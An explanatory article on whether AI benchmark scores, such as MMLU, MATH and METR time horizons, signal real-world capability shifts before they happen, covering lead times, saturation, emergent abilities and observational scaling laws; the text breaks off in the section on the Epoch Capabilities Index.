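# AI benchmarks as early signals of real capability shifts

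## What it means for a benchmark to signal early

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, bugs in real software, mathematical problems or practice computers to break into, and the score is usually the percentage of tasks that a system gets right. AI companies report benchmark scores when they release a model, and most readers use them to see which model is ahead. Forecasters instead want to know whether rising scores are a sign that AI systems will soon be able to do something that matters outside the test.

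If scores on a hacking test climb a year before AI systems begin to find serious flaws in real software, people watching the test have a year to prepare. If the scores climb in the same month or later, the test may still be a good record of progress, but it gives no warning.

The *frontier score* is the best score that any model has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it never falls. *First movement* is the date when the frontier score first rises clearly above chance, which is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and practically zero on a test where the model must write a working program. *Saturation* occurs when the best models score so near the attainable maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. That maximum is often below 100%, because some tasks have wrong answer keys or graders that reject correct solutions.

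A *capability shift* is a change, with an identifiable date, in what AI systems do outside tests, such as a jump in the vulnerabilities they find or the code they write. Epoch AI, a research group that builds and tracks benchmarks, describes two familiar examples in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). The "ChatGPT moment" came when a model could hold a reasonably coherent conversation about almost any topic. The "Claude Code moment", named after Anthropic's coding agent, came when a model could make a reasonable attempt at almost any coding task.

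*Lead time* is the time from a specified event in a benchmark's scores to the capability shift, and it is negative if the shift came first. A benchmark is *leading* if its scores move before a shift, *coincident* if they move with it, *lagging* if they move after it, and *noisy* if they have no steady relation to it. Economists classify business statistics in much the same way. Building permits tend to turn before a recession, payrolls turn with it, and the average length of unemployment turns after it. But American economists can test their indicators better than AI forecasters can, because they have a dozen or so post-war recessions to check them against and a committee that fixes the dates.

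### One benchmark, three lead times

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 tasks, the frontier score rises from 2% to 90% in two years. Grading errors cap the attainable score at 92%. The corresponding capability shift occurs on 1 October 2025, when companies start giving this kind of work to AI systems.

| Date | Frontier score | Event in the scores | Lead time to 1 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 2% | | |
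| 1 July 2024 | 6% | First movement | 15 months |
| 1 January 2025 | 25% | | |
| 1 July 2025 | 60% | Half marks | 3 months |
| 1 January 2026 | 90% | Saturation | −3 months |

Depending on which event we measure from, this benchmark is either a leading indicator that gives more than a year's warning or a lagging one. A lead time is therefore meaningless unless it comes with a named starting event.

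Each figure is also uncertain. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the difference between 2% and 6% is about 0.9 percentage points, so the rise is real. With 100 tasks it is about 2.8 points, and a cautious analyst would wait for the 25% score in January 2025 before reporting movement, which cuts the lead from fifteen months to nine. The date when scores reached 50% depends on how one interpolates between readings. A straight line from 25% to 60% crosses 50% around 10 May 2025, which extends that lead from three months to nearly five. If the test had first been published in January 2025, when models already scored 25%, nobody could have dated the first movement.

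Scores can also appear well after a model's release. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, added Google's Gemini 3 Pro to its running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 3 February 2026, eleven weeks after the model's release. Measuring lead time from the release date therefore overstates how much warning observers had.

The earliest event also gives the vaguest warning. In July 2024, an observer of the invented test had fifteen months left but couldn't have known it, since a score can stay at 6% for years. At 60%, the observer knew much more but had only three months left. Converting the scores to log-odds (the logarithm of successes over failures) helps somewhat. The five scores become −3.9, −2.8, −1.1, 0.4 and 2.2, which is close to a straight line, and extending the line from the first three readings puts a score of 50% in late May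 2025. Real series are rarely this regular, and equal steps in log-odds need not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has the property that makes degrees Celsius useful, which is that one more degree is always the same amount of heat. A small increase in score can accompany a very large increase in capability, or the other way round.

### When a benchmark is used up

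Of the three events, saturation looks the easiest to spot, but it also needs a definition. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the data suggest is reachable. If only the first condition holds, it calls the benchmark stagnant. The difference matters a good deal to forecasters because scores on a stagnant benchmark can start to rise again. Akhtar and Reuel's 2026 slides on the paper give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, where a change in how developers built models ended the plateau.

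Akhtar and colleagues' index divides the gap between the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard by the standard error of that gap to get R, then computes exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when the gap is much larger. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores ranged from 99.2% to 98.2%. They put the standard error of the gap at 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, the gap was 11.4 points and its standard error was 9.3, so R is 1.23 and the index is 0.22.

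Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had a saturation index of 0.7 or higher, which the team labels high or very high saturation. That count is less reliable than it seems, because the team replaces the size of each test by its square root to stop a few giant benchmarks from dominating. This treats MATH-500 as a test of about 22 questions and gives it a standard error of 3.4 points, which is very large for 500 questions that models answer correctly 98 or 99% of the time. With all 500, the standard error drops to 0.7 points and the index to 0.14, which the team would label low. In the team's own sensitivity check, using full test sizes barely changes the ranking of benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of benchmarks keep their label, although most of the others move to a neighbouring one.

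The formula also doesn't include a benchmark's maximum score. LiveBench, whose makers update it regularly to keep the answers out of training data, has an index of 0.99 even though its best models score about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues interpret this as stagnation. The figure of 29 is best taken as the number of benchmarks whose top models have similar scores, which doesn't show how many of those benchmarks the models have mastered.

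The team also tested six guesses about which benchmarks saturate sooner.

| Expected to saturate sooner | Benchmarks in each group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, compared with private ones | 56 and 4 | No meaningful difference |
| English-only tests, compared with multilingual ones | 44 and 16 | A raw gap, but the English-only tests are 16 months older on average |
| Synthetic or hybrid tests, compared with human-written ones | Several types | Expert-written tests hold out better at similar ages; the fully synthetic ones are too new to judge |
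| Closed answers (such as multiple choice), compared with free answers | 28 and 31 | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular tests | All 60 | Age counts; citations do not, once age is in the model |
| Tests built from templates, compared with varied ones | 14 and 46 | No significant difference |

When the team put all the factors into one regression, age and small test size held up best as predictors of saturation. Taken alone, age had a modest effect. 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. Four private tests are also too few to show that secrecy does not help. Still, if saturation depends on how long developers have worked on a test and how many questions it has, two tests of the same skill can saturate at different dates, and a lead time counted from saturation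 partly measures the test's age and size.

### Measuring in hours instead of percentages

One way to deal with benchmarks that become less useful over time is to change the unit of measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that a model can complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

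The researchers began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes. Writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a trading-strategy testing tool by a factor of thirty takes eight hours. Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours. The researchers defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length they had to estimate themselves.

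Next they ran each model about eight times on each task and marked every run as a pass or a fail. Success falls as tasks get longer, so for each model they fitted a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are the parameters fitted for that model. When t equals h, p is one half for any β, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of β determines how steeply p falls as t increases. Setting p = 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

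For a model with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.86, the 50% horizon is two hours and the 80% horizon is 24 minutes. The curve predicts 77% success on half-hour tasks and 23% on eight-hour tasks. This fivefold gap between the two horizons is typical, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

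Time horizons are useful for dating shifts because they remain usable when the set of tasks changes. A single series runs from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, to models with a horizon of a working day, and the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecaster can ask, for example, whether a shift came when the frontier passed five hours, instead of tying the shift to a percentage on a test that later models have outgrown. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and most revised estimates stayed within the old error bars (METR, 2026).

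Those error bars are very wide. In January, METR (2026) quoted a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval covers about three and a half doublings, or two years of the trend. Much of the error is common to all models, since a suite that happens to contain hard tasks lowers every horizon, so the growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimating a lead time requires the horizon itself, not just its growth rate. If a capability shift depended on models reaching five-hour tasks,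 an error of a factor of 2.3 would move the estimated date by about eight months.

The fit becomes less reliable near the top of the suite. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and attributes the width to near-saturation. In March, METR (2026) changed all of that model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and its 50% horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper once it no longer had to fit a few silly mistakes on short tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this suite, and in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, described such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

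Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also challenges the logarithmic scale. The paper estimates from the data how human time translates into difficulty for AI and finds the relation nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The reanalysis in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that the published 80% horizons are roughly ten times too high. It also finds that four different growth curves fit the past data equally well but give different forecasts.

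### Why lead-lag statistics fail here

With AI data, finding the delay at which benchmark scores correlate best with real-world outcomes doesn't identify leading benchmarks. Both series mostly go up, so they can correlate strongly at several delays even if they are unrelated. Suppose a town counts its public car chargers every six months, on the same dates as the invented benchmark, and finds 10, 14, 19, 27 and 38. The chargers have nothing to do with AI, but their correlation with the benchmark scores is 0.99. Shifting the benchmark half a year ahead of the chargers gives 0.98, and shifting it half a year behind gives 0.99.

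Statisticians usually respond by correlating the changes instead of the levels. That leaves four pairs of numbers, with a correlation of 0.81. With so few pairs, unrelated series show a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. Longer series would help, but few benchmarks stay informative long enough to provide them.

Benchmark scores also tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 within a category, and it uses that agreement to combine many of them into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. So when coding scores rise before a shift in coding, law or chemistry scores may well have risen too, which would make the coding test no better an early signal than the others. Still, some of the signal does seem to be specific. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) covers 421 model configurations on twelve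 benchmarks, four of them economic. The economic tests did not form a separate factor, but several factors predicted held-out economic scores better than one general index did. The advantage was small, and it reversed under a different type of statistical model.

Even with perfect data series, there would be few events to compare them against. Coding has had one or two capability shifts, and so has hacking. The dates of these shifts are also debatable. The Claude Code moment could be dated from the product's launch, from a jump in revenue or from the share of new code that agents write, and these dates might be most of a year apart. An analyst who is free to choose among them can make a coincident benchmark look like a leading one.

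The choice of benchmark allows the same freedom. Suppose scores on ten benchmarks in a field first move at random, unrelated dates over three years, and a shift comes near the end. Each benchmark has a one-in-four chance of first moving between three and twelve months before the shift, so the chance that at least one does is 94%. Someone writing the history afterwards will find that benchmark and call it the early signal.

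Benchmark makers add to the effect without meaning to. According to the January note, METR, like most developers, mainly builds tasks that models cannot yet do but may manage in one to two years. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions against the best models of the day. Scores on a new test are therefore likely to start near zero and rise within a couple of years whatever happens in the world, so part of any lead time counted from the first rise reflects how hard the makers chose to make the tasks.

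A fair test would have to start from the benchmarks. It would fix in advance which benchmarks to include, what change in their scores counts as a signal, what counts as a shift, and how long to wait for one. It would then count the signals that no shift followed and the shifts that no signal preceded. If ten benchmarks give a signal and a shift follows within 18 months in four cases, a history that starts from the shifts would show four successes out of four, when the true record is four out of ten. Even that record is informative only if fewer than four in ten ordinary 18-month periods contain a shift.

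Some judgments about whether a benchmark signaled early would have to stay provisional. In August 2026, Epoch AI guessed that fast and reliable computer use, meaning AI that operates ordinary programs with mouse and keyboard, would bring the next rise in adoption, but noted that the typical user still reached AI only through chat apps. Anyone assessing computer-use benchmarks then would have had to record the earlier gains in scores as gains without a real shift, and might have had to revise that judgment later.

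No published study appears to have computed lead times across many benchmarks, by this standard or a looser one. The closest studies measure other delays. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) tracks how many months pass between improvements in each of eight leading developers' best scores on 24 benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares the models in academic evaluations with the best ones available at the time. Neither compares scores with what AI systems later did outside the tests, so for now the evidence on early signals has to come from individual cases, and in each one the dates and the choice of benchmark can be disputed.

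## Knowledge and reasoning tests before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and general-purpose AI assistants soon came into wide use. The release surprised specialists as well as the public. *Emergence* (2025), a review of that concept across the sciences, notes that some people had thought such capabilities were a decade away or even impossible. Yet two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, had been tracking language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, for some time. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

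### MMLU and MATH

MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from practice exams and other free sources. One law question concerns a salesman who ignores a no-trespassing sign and sets off explosives that the owner has buried in the driveway. Can he recover damages? A mathematics question asks how many daps make 42 baps when 4 daps are worth 7 yaps and 5 yaps are worth 3 baps. (The answer is 40.)

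*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports how four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, scored on the test. The three smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what random guessing would score. The largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9% overall, ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. The highest score when the test was launched, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its makers had tuned on other question-answering data. Crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the team estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

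MATH followed in March 2021, with 12,500 problems from American school competitions. The model has to produce the answer itself. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different pairs he can choose. There are seven, six of mixed colors and one all yellow. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) reported scores of 3.0% to 6.9% for the language models of the time. They also gave 20 of the problems to six university students. One who dislikes mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

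Larger models did only slightly better on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% accuracy. They concluded that real progress would require new algorithms.

### The forecasting contest of 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher who had worked on MMLU and MATH, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. About 60 to 70 people gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH. The others tested video recognition and the recognition of images altered to fool the model.

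| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected 52% on MATH in June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought was bold, but the actual score of 50.3% came three years early. The forecasters had weak incentives, roughly $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide their distributions could be. But Steinhardt also paid a well-regarded forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and the actual score was around its 75th percentile for 2026.

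The size of the MATH surprise depends on a single paper, which came out on the day the forecasts closed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) introduced Google's Minerva and gave 6.9% as the best previously published score. If the paper had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic.

Minerva started from PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters that scored 8.8% on MATH. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%. Having the model write 64 solutions to each problem and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3%. Minerva passed 40% with about 10²³ times fewer parameters than the 2021 projection called for. The projection was still fairly accurate about the effect of size alone. The launch scores that best fit it rise by about 1.3 percentage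 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which would put a 540-billion-parameter model at around 10%, close to PaLM's score. The projection failed as a forecast because researchers found the better methods that Hendrycks and colleagues had said were necessary. One of those methods, having models write out their steps before answering, had lowered scores in 2021.

MMLU scores had passed their forecast three months earlier, also without a bigger model, so extrapolating from parameter counts would have missed both advances. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla, which used the same amount of training computation as the company's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on over four times as much text. Chinchilla's score of 67.6%, up from Gopher's 60.0%, was already above the contest's forecast for June 2023.

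Some forecasters learned quickly from the first year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the MATH score reached 69.6% by June 2023, at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, and that the MMLU score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. MATH did not stay difficult for much longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 84.9% on MATH-500, a subset of the test. Forecasters have since moved on to harder mathematics tests.

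### Sudden abilities or sudden scores

While the contest was running, researchers began to debate whether anyone could predict such gains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation and then jumped at 13 billion parameters. They also listed MMLU, because models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing.

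Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed to beat chance at any size under the standard single-example prompt, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major change in design. If abilities often appear this way, chance-level scores on a benchmark don't show how close a jump in ability is.

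Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model independently gets each one right with probability p. If the scorer gives credit only when all ten are right, the expected score is p¹⁰. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that p = exp(−L), where L is the model's average error (its *loss*) per step, and that L falls smoothly as models grow. In the invented example below, L is 0.8 for a model with one billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size.

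| Parameters | Chance of getting one step right | Average steps right out of ten | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 billion | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 billion | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 10 trillion | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |

The number of correct steps rises gradually, with the largest gain at the start, while the all-or-nothing score stays near zero at first and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect, since the 10-billion-parameter model has about a one-in-six chance of solving none of 100 such problems.

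Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether scoring rules could explain sudden jumps in ability between smaller and larger models. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same outputs by how many symbols were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, performance improved steadily with model size. With more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on the whole-answer score. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. The multiple-choice rule gives full credit if the right option is the model's first choice and none otherwise.

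Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in their 2022 paper, which warned that exact-match scoring can make gradual gains look like emergence. They called this explanation incomplete, however, because jumps also occur on tasks with one-word answers. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei added that the strict score is what matters for many tasks. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has little use for a closer wrong answer. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, raised the more practical objection that the Stanford group had not shown how to predict which scores would jump, or when.

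The ten-step arithmetic doesn't apply to MMLU, where each answer is a single letter. Multiple-choice scoring could still create a jump, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this by scoring models on the probability they gave the right option. The jump remained, and it came once a model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. A second smooth measure, the squared error of the probabilities, changed direction at the same level.

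Some jumps also have a visible cause inside the model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models of five sizes, training ten copies of each from different random starting values. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. This happened when the model learned which earlier words to draw on, and copying those patterns into the version saved just before the jump was enough to produce most of the ability. The timing varied between copies, and some small copies never learned the task, but larger models learned it earlier on average. If large models behave the same way, a forecaster could estimate the odds that a model of a given size will have an ability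 but could not predict exactly when in training it will appear.

Both sides were partly right. Strict scoring creates many apparent jumps, but some remain when the scoring changes. A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if it predicts the strict one, and in 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Observational scaling laws, which use existing models' scores on easier tests to predict scores on a hard one, were a later attempt to provide that evidence.

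### Did the tests foretell ChatGPT?

On dates alone, MMLU looks like an excellent early signal. Its scores were well above chance at launch in September 2020, almost 27 months before ChatGPT, and DeepMind published Gopher's score of 60% in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT. MATH was a much later signal, since its first big rise, to 50.3%, came only five months before ChatGPT. Its scores were already slightly above zero at launch, so nobody can properly date when they first rose.

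OpenAI's own models improved on both tests over this period. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, scored 70.0%. On MATH, GPT-3 scored 5.2% in March 2021. By June 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues measured 19.1% for davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model that OpenAI later counted as part of GPT-3.5, although they used different prompts from those of 2021. A general-purpose assistant needs broad knowledge and some ability to reason, and both were clearly increasing.

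The rise in MMLU scores may also have marked the point at which it became possible to turn a language model into an assistant. Wei and colleagues describe experiments in which tuning models to follow written instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse, and helped only at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 had started to beat chance on MMLU at roughly that size.

There is good evidence against that reading. Wei and colleagues note that another team soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions. In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human-written example answers and human rankings of the model's outputs. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Untuned GPT-3 models ten times the size of that small InstructGPT had scored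 at chance on MMLU. If tuning did not raise its score much, evaluators preferred a model that would have scored near chance on MMLU to one that did fairly well.

Neither test was designed to detect this difference. In the standard MMLU set-up, the prompt contains five solved questions followed by a sixth, and the model only has to supply a letter. A model can do this well and still respond to a plain request by rambling or adding more questions of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is hard to grade. MATH requires written answers, but its score depends only on the final result. Neither score measures whether a model understands what a user wants, asks a sensible follow-up question or remembers what the user said three messages ago.

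The clearest example is Chinchilla, which nearly matched GPT-3.5's MMLU score eight months before ChatGPT. DeepMind did not release it to the public, and no shift followed. OpenAI added tuning for conversation and a free website where anyone could try the model. MMLU is therefore best described as a leading indicator of the general ability that assistants needed, but it did not indicate when they would arrive. The closest thing to a direct early signal was probably the InstructGPT comparison, ten months before ChatGPT, which relied on people's preferences between answers. MMLU and MATH did not measure those preferences.

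## Predicting hard tests from easier ones

A hard test gives a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from while every model scores near zero on it. Scores on easier tests keep changing during that time, and if they are related to hard-test scores in a stable way, they can show how close a model is to the point where its hard-test score will climb. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for such a relation in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*.

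Ordinary scaling laws come from training one family of models at several sizes and plotting performance against computing power. This is expensive, a family usually has only three to five models, and the curve applies only to that family. An *observational scaling law* instead uses the scores of existing models, without training new ones.

### From a table of scores to a prediction

Ruan and colleagues began by tabulating the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, GSM8K's school mathematics problems and HumanEval's programming exercises.

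They then compressed the table with principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues treat the three as *latent capabilities*, meaning unobserved quantities inferred from many scores. The first is roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

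Within a family, each capability S rises in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of training computation C:

S = θ log C + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same computation. Within families, the fit for the first component was very close (R² above 0.9, where 1 is perfect). Computation is measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations), and a good estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta's Llama-2 7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

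The last step links the capabilities to the hard task with a logistic curve, fitted across all families at once:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Here p is the predicted score. Each capability is a weighted sum of test scores, so x is too, and anyone can work out a prediction by hand. The table below shows the calculation for two-digit multiplication, using the weights that Ruan and colleagues published in advance as a prediction for future models. They left GSM8K out of this formula so that they would not be using one arithmetic test to predict another. Phi-2 is a small Microsoft model.

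| Easier test | Weight | Llama-2 7B: score | Score × weight | Phi-2: score | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.62 | 0.438 | 0.71 | 0.579 | 0.94 |
| ARC-C | 1.95 | 0.531 | 1.03 | 0.610 | 1.19 |
| HellaSwag | 0.55 | 0.777 | 0.43 | 0.749 | 0.41 |
| Winogrande | −0.63 | 0.740 | −0.47 | 0.735 | −0.46 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.390 | 0.05 | 0.442 | 0.06 |
| XWinograd | 6.80 | 0.755 | 5.13 | 0.527 | 3.58 |
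| HumanEval | 6.52 | 0.128 | 0.83 | 0.494 | 3.22 |
| Constant | | | −8.00 | | −8.00 |
| x (before rounding) | | | −0.27 | | 0.94 |
| Predicted score | | | 43% | | 72% |

The same prediction can be expressed in terms of training computation. For the Llama-2 family, x is about 2.22 log₁₀(C) − 4.45, with C in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Setting x to Phi-2's 0.94 gives a C of 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, so on this task Phi-2 performs like a Llama-2 model trained with about twelve times as much computation as Phi-2 used. Part of that advantage arises because Phi-2 was trained partly on text generated by other models, and the estimate leaves out the computation used to generate it.

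The weights are odd. XWinograd, a set of language puzzles in several languages, counts slightly more than programming in predicting multiplication. In the formula for three-digit subtraction its weight is 34, so ten more points on XWinograd would raise a model's predicted score from 15% to 84%. Language puzzles presumably don't teach subtraction. The weights reflect correlations between scores in this set of models, which are enough for prediction as long as later models resemble the earlier ones.

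### How well it predicted

To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on weaker models and predicted the performance of stronger ones. The usual cut-off was the amount of computation used to train Llama-2 7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for testing. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: the two kinds of arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of the usual level because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores.

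The curves were smooth and predicted fairly accurately where the rise would occur, even when the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance. Ruan and colleagues also varied the cut-off and added up the errors. In seven of eight set-ups, the three components gave much lower total error than training computation or model size. One task with less accurate predictions was transliterating words into phonetic script, where the predicted curve had the right general shape but missed the actual trend, possibly because none of the eight tests covers anything similar.

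The formulas were published in May 2024 and checked that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model below the cut-off. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well. This test is better evidence than the original split, because nobody could have tuned the method to models that didn't exist yet.

For agents, meaning models that take many actions in a row to finish a task, they used two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They held out the top tenth of models (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard) and predicted their scores from models at least ten percentage points weaker. The predictions were close and relied heavily on programming scores, but each test covered only one or two models. When they instead held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the predictions were somewhat too low.

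The formula converted GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, HumanEval and the other easier tests into an agent score, so the result was not a forecast made before GPT-4 existed. This method avoids the need to run a hard test, but it gives no warning before a model is finished unless someone also forecasts the easy scores.

The method is perhaps most useful for techniques that help large models much more than small ones. On GSM8K, the fitted curves give a model at the level of Llama-2 7B about 6% if it answers directly and 17% if it writes out its reasoning first, compared with 17% and 61% at the level of Llama-2 70B. A researcher who tried the technique only on the small model would see a gain of about ten points and might not guess that it would grow to 44 in the large one. Taking the most common of five reasoned answers adds about one more point for the small model and five for the large one. Ruan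 and colleagues fitted all of these curves on weak models, and the curves predicted the scores of stronger models reasonably well, although the predictions for direct answers were a bit off for models released later.

Later work has tried to loosen the method's assumptions. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the latent capabilities but allows more differences between model families. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) drop the fixed curve in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, because scores on some tasks level off as models grow and scores on others fall. They trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones during training. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws.

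### One number per model

Ruan and colleagues needed nearly every model to have a score on every test. That is impossible over longer periods, because developers stop running old tests once models have mastered them, and early models score zero on new ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a statistical model that works with missing scores, and that model became the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

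Each model m gets a single capability C, each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and a logistic curve joins them:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

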